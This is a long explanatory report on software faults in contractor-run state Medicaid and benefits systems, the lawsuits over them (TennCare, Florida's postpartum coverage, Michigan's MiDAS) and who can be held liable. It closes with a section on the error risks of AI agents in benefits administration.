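Deloitte spokesperson Karen Walsh said, "We don't get a change request to fix an issue." Tennessee's Medicaid agency also said it would not pay to fix a contractor's errors. But states have used change requests to deal with faults. Kentucky used one for the fault that blocked Likens's application, calling the fault a "limitation of the system". Michigan sent Deloitte a change request after advocates complained that disabled people were being put in a family-planning plan. Bridges must now evaluate every other kind of coverage before approving that plan, but the state told Pradhan and colleagues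 that the change was "not to correct system errors".

These statements can all be sincere, because a system can do exactly what the state ordered and still turn away people who qualify. Officials also have a reason to avoid calling something an error, since people may then ask who else it harmed.

Jamie Perkins, who worked on making Colorado's Medicaid letters easier to understand, told KFF Health News that the state was paying Deloitte to fix problems Deloitte had caused. She left in 2021, frustrated that many of her improvements had not reached the system. Colorado replied that its contract now has procedures for problems the contractor causes and that most of the letters have been rewritten.

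Spending totals don't show how much states pay for contractors' mistakes. In Tennessee, the maximum Deloitte could earn from change orders rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state attributed the increase to modernisation and new federal requirements during the pandemic. The maximum covers those projects and any repairs together, so an outsider can't separate their costs.

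### The queue for programmers' time

States usually buy a fixed number of hours or updates each year, and repairs must share that allotment with every other change. Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests for Georgia's system in 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, equivalent to 50 years of full-time work by one person. Georgia said it had made changes to follow new federal and state policies, meet business needs and improve how the system worked.

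The order in which an agency makes repairs can matter as much as the number of programmers. Suppose a team makes one repair at a time. The repair Ruth needs would take one week and help 5,000 people, and another would take 20 weeks and help 8,000. If officials ranked the repairs by the number of people affected, they would do the longer one first, and Ruth would wait 21 weeks. Doing hers first would help the 5,000 people 20 weeks sooner and make the 8,000 wait one extra week. Texas told KFF Health News that it considers several factors, including how many people a fault affects. An agency should also consider how long the repair will take and whether people are losing coverage or only receiving a badly worded letter.

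Until a fault is repaired, caseworkers may use a workaround, a set of manual steps that gets the right result despite the fault. Texas had 45 active workarounds in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. Deloitte's Texas contract describes workarounds as a way to keep operating "without affecting client benefits". They protect people if every caseworker remembers every step, but they slow down applications and make the permanent repair seem less urgent.

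### Florida's new mothers

Florida used to give women two months of Medicaid after a birth. It passed a law in 2021 to extend this to 12 months, and federal regulators approved the change in 2022. William Roberts, a state employee who reviews eligibility decisions, testified in July 2024 that officials had discovered in April 2023 that the system "had reverted back" to two months. Florida also restarted eligibility checks after the pandemic in April 2023, and later removed nearly two million people from Medicaid.

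It is harder to establish when Deloitte learned of the fault. Harikumar Kallumkal, the Deloitte managing director responsible for Florida's system, first testified that the software had been giving mothers 12 months of coverage. He then said he did not believe the problem was a defect, but that Deloitte had fixed it without charging the state. He also described a separate defect, in which the system failed to load some historical data needed to decide postpartum coverage. He did not know how many cases it had affected.

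Kallumkal testified that Deloitte had fixed the problem by April or May 2024, according to KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid*. Deloitte therefore knew about the problem by then, at most about a year after the state did, but the reported testimony doesn't show when it found out. The repair took about a year if state officials told the company in April 2023, but they caused some of the delay if they waited.

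The state said its staff corrected cases by hand until the system was updated, which could help only the mothers whose cases somebody noticed. In May 2024, the state wrote to Mandi Rokx that she and her three-month-old daughter would lose coverage on 31 May because Rokx had not completed her renewal. Rokx said she had sent everything the state requested. She paid for the baby's check-ups herself, then went to a free health fair. Her case may have had another cause, because the letter gave a different reason and arrived around the time of the repair. She got her coverage back with help from the Florida Health Justice Project, a legal aid group whose lawyers often contact the agency's general counsel directly.

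Nobody has published a reliable count of the mothers who wrongly lost coverage. The state estimated that 19,802 women had been removed from pregnancy coverage by March 2024. Some of them may no longer have qualified, and the estimate leaves out women removed over paperwork, so the number who wrongly lost coverage could be lower or higher.

### Rewriting Florida's letters

The mothers' stories emerged in a class action over Florida's termination letters, which the plaintiffs said did not explain the state's decisions. In October 2023, soon after the lawsuit began, the state asked Deloitte to estimate the work needed to change the letters. Deloitte estimated about 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 that Florida set aside each year for revisions. Kallumkal acknowledged under cross-examination that the company earns more revenue from extra hours. Deloitte later offered a narrower version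 that would take 12,000 hours, which would have left 600 hours that year for all other changes.

Officials had known of complaints about the notices for years. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) cites a 2018 study, commissioned by MACPAC, in which state staff reportedly described the notices as confusing. Judge Marcia Morales Howard treated the study as evidence that the agency knew of the criticism, but not as proof that staff held that view.

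In January 2026 Howard ruled that the letters were unconstitutional. She gave the state two months to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people who had lost coverage for financial reasons and had not re-enrolled (WLRN, 2026). Florida had maintained that it could not fix the letters, but it fixed them within months under the court order, according to *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

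The speed of the repair suggests that low priority had delayed it more than the programming work had. Under an allowance of 12,600 hours a year, a 28,000-hour job would take more than two years, even if Florida made no other changes to the system. But the allowance is a budget limit, and 14 full-time programmers could do the same work in about a year.

### Tennessee's letters and appeals

TennCare's letters and appeals rules also made it harder for people to get errors corrected. Until December 2022, every letter ending someone's coverage cited the same 95-page set of eligibility rules, and more than 179,000 people received this citation. They would have had to search the 95 pages for an eligibility category they might never have heard of.

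TennCare's Kimberly Hagan admitted that federal law required a specific citation. She said TennCare was rewriting its rules when the system launched. The rules became final in August 2019, but TennCare left the citation unchanged for more than three years because, she testified, "there were other system changes" it considered critical. The state also argued that its letters gave a reason in plain English and that more specific citations might have introduced mistakes. In the opinion for the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found these explanations not credible.

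The pandemic pause in terminations makes the delay harder to judge. Fewer people were receiving these letters, so fixing the letters may have seemed less urgent, but TennCare also had time to fix them before terminations resumed.

TennCare's appeals policy created another obstacle. If staff had not already settled an appeal in the person's favour, an agency lawyer looked for a "valid factual dispute", meaning a claimed mistake that would change the result. If the lawyer found none, TennCare asked the person to identify one and closed the appeal if the answer did not satisfy the agency. TennCare told 5,238 people that they could have a hearing only if they thought it had made "a mistake about a fact". It changed this wording after a court hearing in March 2022, but by the 2024 ruling it had not sent those people a corrected letter.

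The state defended the policy as a way to screen out people who only wanted the law changed, since federal rules don't require a hearing for them. But it also screened out people like Samantha Turner, who appealed after two of her children lost or were refused coverage because of a software defect. When a call-centre worker asked why she was appealing, she replied, "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible." TennCare asked for more information, received none by its deadline and closed both appeals without a hearing. Crenshaw ruled that the policy was unlawful, though he approved of settling appeals without a hearing when the agency agrees with the person appealing.

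From March 2019 to October 2022, 5,767 timely appeals ended without a hearing, a decision in the person's favour or a withdrawal. Some of these appeals would have failed at a hearing. But the policy required people to identify the agency's mistake, which they could rarely do without seeing how the software had reached its decision.

TennCare also failed to tell people who lost coverage because of missing paperwork that they had 90 days to send it. If the paperwork shows that they still qualify, TennCare must restore their coverage from the date it ended. For example, if Dana's coverage ends on 31 May because a payslip is missing and she sends it on 20 July, her coverage will be restored from 31 May. If nobody tells her this and she files a new application instead, she may be left with unpaid bills from the weeks in between.

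Hagan testified that TennCare left the 90-day window out of its letters so that people would not delay sending their documents. The concern is reasonable, but the state offered no credible evidence for it. The window helped Faith Grace, a disabled woman who had lost help with her Medicare premiums. TennCare received her missing documents on the last day of the window and restored the help, including for the time she had gone without it.

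### Carlissa Caudill's two appeals and two applications

Carlissa Caudill was one of the SSI recipients the software failed to recognise. On 30 May 2019, TennCare warned her that her coverage would soon end and sent her a questionnaire. None of its questions were about SSI. She answered no to all but one, and wrote in the margin that she had advanced lung disease.

| What she tried | Date in 2019 | Result |
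|---|---|---|
| First appeal | 13 June | TennCare closed it on 6 September because she had not identified a mistake |
| Second appeal | 19 August | TennCare closed it on 12 November, after restoring her coverage |
| First new application | September | Denied: TennCare said she fitted no category |
| Second new application | 30 September | Denied for the same reason |

TennCare mishandled even the first appeal. It wrongly told her that she had filed too late to keep her coverage, and did not admit the mistake until 2 July. On 31 July it asked her what error she thought TennCare had made. When it closed that appeal in September, it also ended her coverage, although she had filed her second appeal before the deadline for keeping her benefits. A call-centre worker suggested that she apply again, which sent her details back through the software that had failed to recognise her SSI.

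On 17 October the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal aid group, wrote to TennCare that she received SSI. TennCare confirmed this on 6 November and backdated her coverage. She had spent nearly five months contesting the decision, and TennCare corrected it within three weeks of the lawyers' letter. She could have supplied the deciding fact in June if the form had asked for it. TennCare did not add questions about past SSI to its forms until September 2023, more than four years after the system launched.

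### One case, the rule and everyone affected

A caseworker can restore Ruth's coverage, and programmers can correct the rule for disabled widows so that the next widow keeps hers, but neither repair helps the people who lost coverage earlier and never appealed. The state still has to find them, restore their coverage and deal with the bills they paid or the care they missed.

Georgia had to fix its software and correct existing cases separately. Its system, also run by Deloitte, was taking back too much from families whom the state had overpaid. Federal rules limit these deductions from food aid, but some families lost their entire benefit. The state identified the defect on 29 April 2022. According to an early report, it might affect more than 25,000 cases. Georgia installed a fix in mid-February 2024, but it did not correct all the existing cases. That required a change request for a one-time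 mass update, with a target date of 1 March, nearly two years after the state had identified the defect.

Restoring coverage doesn't always make up for the full loss. The state removed Samantha Turner's son Jackson from TennCare in July 2018 over a renewal form that she says never arrived, and he went without coverage until February 2020. TennCare backdated his coverage only to a September 2019 application, leaving more than 14 months uncovered. Even full backdating would not have made up for Caudill's loss, because she had put off treatment she couldn't pay for. Compensating someone for missed care requires deciding how much it harmed them, which a software update can't do.

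### The risks of a rushed repair

A quick repair can harm people whose cases were handled correctly. Jeanne Gavigan, a woman with Down syndrome, qualifies for TennCare as a disabled adult child, but the state keeps her in a different category because moving her would end her eligibility for a programme of long-term services. When TennCare discovered that it had overlooked people in the disabled adult children category, moving everyone who qualified into it at once would have helped people like Michael Hill but cut off Gavigan's services. Testers need time to look for cases like hers.

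Agencies also have to make some legal changes before they have fixed every known fault. States must have their new Medicaid work requirements running by January 2027, and they may need the same programmers to build these and to fix faults. Pamela Herd, a University of Michigan professor who studies bureaucratic obstacles to benefits, told Pradhan and colleagues that when these systems get overloaded, "everyone gets impacted".

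These are good reasons to delay a change to the code, but a state can stop ending people's coverage in the meantime. In November 2023 Oregon decided that people might not understand its letters about income and savings limits. It restored medical benefits to people it had removed under those limits and paused further closures until it could improve the letters. During a pause like this, the state pays for some people who no longer qualify, but programmers have time to test a repair while eligible people keep their coverage.

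## Who can be held liable

Correcting a faulty rule doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. Suppose Ruth loses her Medicaid for four months because of such a rule. She spends $900 on medicine and misses an operation, which leaves her with a lasting injury. American law offers her up to six ways to seek compensation, but most can cover only part of her loss.

| Route | What Ruth must show | What it can bring | What often blocks it |
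|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the agency | She still qualified | Coverage, usually backdated | Short deadlines and unclear letters |
| Court order against the official in charge | The agency is breaking federal law, and she faces continuing or future harm | Lawful decisions and notices from now on | The state may fix her case before the ruling |
| Damages from an official | That person violated a clearly established right | Money for the injury | Official immunity |
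| Damages from the state | The state violated her rights, and the law lets her claim money for it | Money for the injury | State immunity and filing deadlines |
| Damages from the contractor | The company acted for the state and helped cause the violation | Money for the injury | Disputes over who made the decisions |
| Consumer-protection complaint | The company acted unfairly or deceptively | An investigation and perhaps an order | The regulator doesn't have to act |

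### Appeals and court orders

An appeal is usually the quickest route. If Ruth proves that she qualified all along, backdated coverage can pay for the medicine, but a hearing officer can't compensate her for the injury.

Because of state immunity, people can't sue a state for damages in federal court unless it consents, with few exceptions. They can sue the official who runs the programme, in an official capacity, for an order to obey federal law from now on. The order binds the agency in practice, but it can't make the state pay for the four months Ruth has already lost. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling involving Planned Parenthood also made it harder to sue over a breach of the Medicaid Act alone, although people can still bring claims under the Constitution.

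These rules probably explain why the plaintiffs in *A.M.C. v. Smith* sued only TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, and sought no damages. The opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes claims about the conduct of "myriad TennCare subdivisions, officials, agents, and contractors", but Smith was the person who could change all of it. Deloitte had no authority to restore anyone's coverage. Damages would also have required proving what each of thousands of people had lost, which would have made a class action much harder to bring.

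To help people recover past losses, the plaintiffs asked the judge to make TennCare write to everyone who had lost coverage and explain that a state procedure could determine whether they qualified for past benefits. A federal judge can order a state to send that letter, but can't order it to pay the benefits.

Suits over an agency's future conduct can still lead to refunds. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several people accused of fraud sued Michigan's unemployment agency over MiDAS and settled in early 2017, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the fraud findings. The refunds that followed only returned money the agency had wrongly taken.

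### Suing officials and companies over MiDAS

Ruth could sue an official for damages under Section 1983, a federal statute that covers anyone who violates a person's federal rights while acting with state authority. She would have to prove what that official personally did, because supervisors aren't automatically liable for their staff's mistakes. She would also have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier rulings had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful.

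Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants tested these rules in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, filed in March 2017. Courthouse News reported that they sought punitive damages and an order barring the companies from designing or maintaining software for the agency. Their amended complaint named three companies and 19 people, seven from the agency and 12 from the companies.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, the companies being sued argued that the case could not go ahead without the state, which had hired them and controlled the system. But the state was immune from a damages claim in federal court, so accepting this argument could have ended the case. Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan rejected it in 2018, reasoning that the agency employees who were also being sued had ample motive to defend the programme.

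Lawson dismissed the state-law claims, including negligence and breach of warranty. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let the due process claim against the officials continue but rejected the plaintiffs' claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The judges warned the plaintiffs that they would later need evidence for their allegations.

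In late 2020 Lawson refused to certify a class, so the case covered only the five named plaintiffs. A month later another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, asked to join and represent a class. Her lawyer had been "willing to sit back" while others sued on everyone's behalf, and the courts ruled that she had waited too long.

| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAS Institute | Supplied fraud-detection software | No longer a defendant by December 2020 |
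| FAST Enterprises | Built MiDAS | Failed to have the claim dismissed; settled |
| CSG Government Solutions | Advised the agency and managed the project | Failed to have the claim dismissed; settled |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey | Agency director from April 2014 | Lost on immunity in 2021; won on appeal in 2023 |
| Stephen Geskey | Led policy and procedures | Lost on immunity in 2021; won on appeal in 2023 |
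| Shemin Blundell, Doris Mitchell, Debra Singleton | Worked on collections and bankruptcy cases | Dismissed in March 2021 |
| Clayton Tierney, Julie McMurtry | Agency officials | No longer defendants by December 2020 |
| 12 company employees | Worked for SAS, FAST or CSG | No longer defendants by December 2020 |

Lawson also dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, in March 2021 because Pak had suffered no constitutional injury. That left four.

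### Can a company blame the state?

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the Eastern District of Michigan, FAST and CSG both argued that the agency had caused the harm. To hold either company liable, the plaintiffs had to show that the harm was foreseeable and would not have happened without that company's work. In March 2021, Judge Lawson found enough evidence on both points for a trial.

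The case against CSG rested partly on the request for bids, which the state had relied on CSG's expertise to write. The request called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention." CSG had also advised the agency to average people's earnings, though it had wanted an examiner to review each result. Lawson compared CSG to a probation department that had recommended religious alcohol treatment for an offender in an earlier case. The judge in that case made the final decision, but the department could still be liable because a judge would naturally follow its advice.

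FAST had a better argument, since the agency wrote the rules and had treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before hiring FAST. But FAST had agreed in its contract that its templates would meet legal requirements for delivering notices. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that this defence protects companies that rely on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

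A contractor can be liable under Section 1983 only if it acted for the state. A government contract isn't enough to show this, even if almost all of the company's revenue is public money. Courts look for a close connection between the government and the specific conduct that caused the harm. The federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that connection in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022) because the companies' employees worked alongside state staff under a state manager. Fast Enterprises' employees also continually sought the state agency's approval for their work.

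That reasoning weakens the contractors' usual defence that the state caused the harm. A company can support that defence by showing it followed the state's orders closely, but doing so also gives a court more reason to treat the company as part of the state.

### Why the officials won on appeal

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The majority found no earlier ruling that made the agency's treatment of the four remaining plaintiffs clearly unlawful. Earlier rulings against cutting off benefits without a hearing, including *Goldberg v. Kelly*, concerned people who were still being paid, but these plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The agency then took their tax refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits, months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal.

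The judges in the majority agreed that it made no sense to let the MiDAS software decide whether someone had intended to cheat, or to spread a person's income evenly across weeks. But they found no evidence linking the two officials to the problems with delivering notices. They said they would have reached the same result if staff had made every decision.

The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when the agency issued its fraud finding, and wanted a jury to decide whether the officials were responsible. Many people did not learn of the finding until the state took their refunds or wages.

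The officials in *Elder v. Gillespie*, the Arkansas home-care case, were in a weaker position because the state had stopped people's care before a hearing. The appeals court let the claims against them personally continue, and the state later settled. Ruth also lost coverage she was already receiving, so her claim would resemble that one more than Cahoo's. But the Sixth Circuit majority chose not to decide whether Michigan's notices were unconstitutional, so another official who uses similar notices can still argue that the law is unclear.

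Private companies don't have qualified immunity, so the claims against FAST and CSG remained. The four plaintiffs then settled for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for their alleged harms. Lawyers for both companies said they would have won if the case had gone to trial.

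### Damages from the state in Bauserman

Grant Bauserman and Teddy Broe sued Michigan's unemployment agency itself in state court. In December 2014, the agency had accused Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his case. That September, it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone, and it later returned his money.

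The agency's first defence was that the plaintiffs had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit for suing began when the state first took their property, not when it sent the fraud notice. Bauserman and Broe could therefore continue their claims, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, could not.

The larger question was whether people could get money from the state for a violation of its constitution. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices ruled that they could, with two exceptions:

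- The constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right.
- Another branch already provides an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

Neither applied. The ordinary appeals process did not adequately address the plaintiffs' complaint that the state had used MiDAS to take their property without due process. The court also ruled that the state can be liable for its employees' actions whether or not they are following official policy. According to AP's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022), Justice Megan Cavanagh's majority opinion made the state liable for any harm it causes by violating people's constitutional rights.

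Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that courts can stop unconstitutional conduct but only the legislature can create a right to money damages. Federal law has moved toward his view. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts the Michigan ruling with a US Supreme Court decision weeks earlier that nearly ended new damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution. The Michigan ruling applies only to that state's constitution, so Ruth could benefit only if she lived in Michigan or in a state with a similar rule.

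Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge approved it in January 2024. The filing deadline excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused, because only those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part. Of the 8,205 eligible people the lawyers identified, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). That is about 8% of the 40,000 people usually estimated to have been accused, though many of the others had never paid anything.

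After legal fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for claimants. Of this, $8.8 million was for financial losses, or roughly $2,745 per claimant. The other $4.4 million was for hardships such as eviction and bankruptcy, and 969 people received an average of $4,131 from it. Everyone who qualified got back more than the state had taken.

Nakeya Brown travelled from Florida to object that she had received nothing. The state had first taken her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date, but a hearing judge had earlier ruled that she had quit her job voluntarily, which made her ineligible for benefits. She disputed the ruling, but the judge approving the settlement had no power to change it.

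### The complaint about Deloitte

The National Health Law Program's 2024 complaint about Deloitte relied on consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Wrongly losing health coverage could count as such a harm, since people can't choose which company runs their state's system. Deloitte could respond that the state is its customer and makes the decisions.

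In an investigation, the FTC could compare Deloitte's error records across states, which someone appealing a single decision can't do. But the people affected can't force the FTC to investigate, and the complaint itself gives them no right to compensation. No public action against Deloitte has followed.

### Who is responsible, and who pays?

In the MiDAS case, almost everyone could point to someone else:

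- Moffett-Massey became director after the agency had largely put MiDAS in place, and said she knew of no problems with it.
- Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency ignored him.
- Singleton ran a collections unit but had no power to stop collections.
- Mitchell's unit assembled files for opposing people's bankruptcies without checking whether the fraud findings were valid.
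- CSG's chief executive, John Walsworth, said the state decided whether the system was legal.

The records support parts of these accounts, though some of the accounts may be self-serving. Tierney, the state manager, testified that the agency alone controlled the rules in MiDAS, according to the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. This supports the contractors' argument that states own these systems and set their rules. But it doesn't excuse a company's bad advice or broken promises, and Lawson noted that a contributor to an injury is not cleared because others contributed too.

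Courts have responded to this blame-shifting by holding the agency responsible, no matter who wrote the code. Judge Waverly Crenshaw did so in Tennessee, and this is the right approach for correcting decisions. Ruth shouldn't have to find out whether an official or a programmer left out the widows' category before she can get her coverage back.

The agency is clearly responsible for correcting an error, but it is much less clear who must compensate the people harmed. A federal court can order the agency to obey the law, but immunity protects the state, and often its officials, from paying for the harm. The contractor may also pay nothing unless it settles or someone proves its part in the violation.

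When the government does pay, taxpayers bear the cost, as they did in *Bauserman* and in Australia's Robodebt settlements. A state could try to recover the money from its contractor, as Indiana did from IBM, but any award would go to the state. DiJuana Davis's side won in Tennessee, but the plaintiffs did not seek damages, so the case will not compensate her for the pregnancy complications that followed her missed surgery.

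## AI agents in benefits administration

Michigan, whose MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, now uses AI to review food-aid cases before the state pays benefits. An employee still makes each decision. Most AI tools in American benefit agencies also leave decisions to a person, and only read documents, look for likely mistakes or draft text. An AI agent could gather an applicant's records, work out whether the applicant qualifies and update the case. Contractors already sell agents for parts of that work.

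### What is in use and what is on order

Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA, which runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI applications. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors before an employee approves a case. The state also uses software that copies figures from payslips, and staff can check the result, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

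Nevada bought its food-aid tool from SAS, which also supplied fraud-detection software for MiDAS. Each month the software scores the state's cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and caseworkers investigate the riskiest. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislators have approved $4 million for similar technology, Blake reported.

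Nevada also uses AI to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. The software reviews the hearing transcript, applies state law and writes a decision for the referee to check. The start date is unclear. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a state official credited the tool with nearly clearing the backlog. Ten months later, AP (2026) reported that the state was still rolling it out, at a total cost of $2.6 million, after disappointing accuracy had caused delays. The official may have been describing a trial. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article, describes the tool as already in use.

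Deloitte sells AI agents that run on top of existing eligibility systems. Deloitte (2026) announced that these agents could gather evidence for renewals from several databases and documents, but did not name a state that uses them for this. Deloitte's sales page, *HealthIntelligence™*, advertises more than 20 Medicaid agents and software that drafts recommendations for appeals.

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Who decides |
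|---|---|---|
| Michigan's food-aid case reader | Live | Eligibility specialist |
| Nevada's food-aid risk scores | Live | Caseworker |
| West Virginia's food-aid risk scores | Bought, not fully working | Caseworker |
| Nevada's draft appeal rulings | Rolled out after delays | Appeals referee |
| Code for America and Anthropic's policy assistant | Pilot | Caseworker |
| Deloitte's agents for Medicaid renewals | On sale | Agency staff |
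| Social Security's phone bot | Live | It answers questions and doesn't decide eligibility |

Most software that already finishes cases without an employee is much simpler than an AI agent. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists "bots" that follow fixed rules. In Illinois and New Mexico, they process a household's periodic report if nothing has changed and otherwise pass it to a worker. A Texas bot updates the case and sends a notice to end the benefit if state and Social Security records both show that someone who lived alone has died.

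States have to notify the federal government about such bots, but they need its approval before they use AI. For food aid, "merit" staff, who are public employees hired through the civil service, normally make the final decision. However, in a separate memo, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service invited states to propose tests in which other personnel certify cases. In such a test, a contractor's employee could approve an AI agent's work.

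### What Michigan has reported so far

David Knezek, the Michigan health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the case reader had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), he also said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. Blake links the same sum to all 17,500 reviews. The average is about $100 a case by Michigan Public's account and less than $9 by Blake's.

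Neither figure shows how often the tool is wrong, and the state has not disclosed that. Suppose 1,750 of the 17,500 cases (10%) contain an error. If the tool catches 80% of them, it flags 1,400 cases correctly. If it also flags 10% of the 15,750 cases without errors, it adds 1,575 false alarms, and more than half of its flags are wrong. A careful employee would clear the wrongly flagged households, but those households might wait longer for food aid, and an employee with a long queue might trust the flag.

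In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights group, asked for the tool's test results, contracts and audit logs. Its *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues that the new federal penalties for payment errors give the state a reason to err towards denial. The state answers that its staff make every decision. That is an important difference from MiDAS, but when Michigan rechecked the cases that MiDAS had flagged and sent to an investigator, it reversed 44% of those fraud findings too.

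### How an agent differs from a rule-based system

A rule-based system applies fixed business rules, while most AI agents rely on a large language model, which produces text by predicting what should come next. Gizmodo reported that Nevada's designers tried to keep the model's output consistent with the law by having the software first retrieve relevant passages from a database of unemployment law and past appeals. This makes invented law less likely, but the model can still misread a passage or apply the wrong one.

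| | Rule-based system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same data produce the same result | The same file can produce different results on different runs |
| Explanation | A programmer can trace a result to particular rules | The agent can write a clear reason, but it may not match how the agent reached the result |
| Testing | Testers can check every rule, though not every combination | Testers can only sample, because documents and wording vary endlessly |
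| Updates | A changed rule mainly affects the cases it covers | A new model can change results in any kind of case |
| Record-keeping | The data, the rules and the software version are enough to reconstruct a decision | The state also needs the agent's instructions, the model version and a log of every search and document |

The older systems often fell short of what the left-hand column describes. Nobody in Arkansas's department could explain its algorithm, and Tennessee's software consistently repeated the same wrong result. But Brant Fries could work through Ethel Jacobs's answers by hand and show a court where the software had gone wrong. If an AI agent had set her hours, running it again might have produced a third number and left the first two unexplained.

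A state can combine the two approaches by having an agent read the documents and a rule-based system apply the law. Ruth's lawyer could then check the calculation, but the facts would still come from the agent. If the agent recorded her widow's benefit as wages, the software would calculate correctly from a false record, as Tennessee's did for people in the wrong category.

### The model developer as another party

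A contractor that builds an agent usually relies on another company's model and may also use other firms' platforms. The products Deloitte offered for the Medicaid work requirement ran partly on technology from Nvidia, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake (Deloitte, 2025). If an agent wrongly ended a recipient's coverage, the cause could be the state's instructions, the contractor's design, the developer's model or a platform that failed to deliver a document.

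AI developers often replace their models and eventually retire the old ones. Suppose a contractor tests its agent on 2,000 past cases, including 100 involving disabled widows, before the state launches it. Six months later, the developer retires the agent's model and the contractor switches to a newer one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 2,000 cases | 40 (2%) | 30 (1.5%) |
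| Errors among the 100 widows | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |

The new model is better overall but four times worse for people like Ruth. Nobody asked for that change, and the new model would look like an improvement in a test that measured only total accuracy.

The old argument over whether a change is a defect or a new requirement would then involve a third party, the AI developer. The contractor could argue that its code hadn't changed and that retesting was extra work. The developer probably has no contract with the state. Officials could ask to stay on the old version, but only until the developer withdrew it.

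SAS plans to keep training Nevada's model as each month's data arrive. It expects this to make the scores more precise and the model better at telling honest mistakes from fraud. The second claim deserves caution because MiDAS failed badly at inferring intent from mismatched records.

AI developers do not have to explain how their products work, and many treat the details as proprietary, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). In Idaho, experts found the flaws in the budget formula once a court made the state hand over a spreadsheet. Even with all of a language model's billions of numerical settings, an expert would struggle to explain why it had rejected a particular person.

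### How small errors add up

A renewal can involve many steps: opening the file, reading each payslip, matching names, checking each category, writing the letter. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it completes *n* steps without any error is:

P(no error) = pⁿ

If an AI agent processes each renewal in 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors independent across steps, about 82% of renewals would be free of error (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818). In a state with 100,000 renewals, about 18,200 would contain at least one error.

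| Accuracy at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The agent would need about 99.95% accuracy at each step to get 99% of 20-step cases entirely right. Some errors would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name in a note. The agent or a caseworker could catch others later by reviewing the file.

The 82% figure is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent. One mistake can cause others. If an agent reads Dana's monthly pay as weekly pay, every later calculation will be wrong. Some files are also harder than others. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 people's cases, each with 20 steps, and gets 1% of the steps wrong, for a total of 200 errors. If the errors fall at random, they will affect about 182 people. If they all fall in difficult files, with 10 in each, they will affect only 20.

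Even if the agent's average accuracy is 99%, the 20 people who receive wrong decisions could all be disabled widows, a group that would then have little chance of a correct decision. Asking the same model to check its own work may not help them, because it could make the same mistake about their category.

A shared model creates the same problem among states. If 25 states each buy their own system, and each system has an independent 4% chance of overlooking the widows' category, on average one state will have the fault, and the chance that all 25 have it is practically zero. If all 25 use one model and the fault lies in that model, the average is still one state, but there is a 4% chance that every state has the fault and a 96% chance that none does. If every state had it, officials who compared their results with a neighbour's would see nothing unusual.

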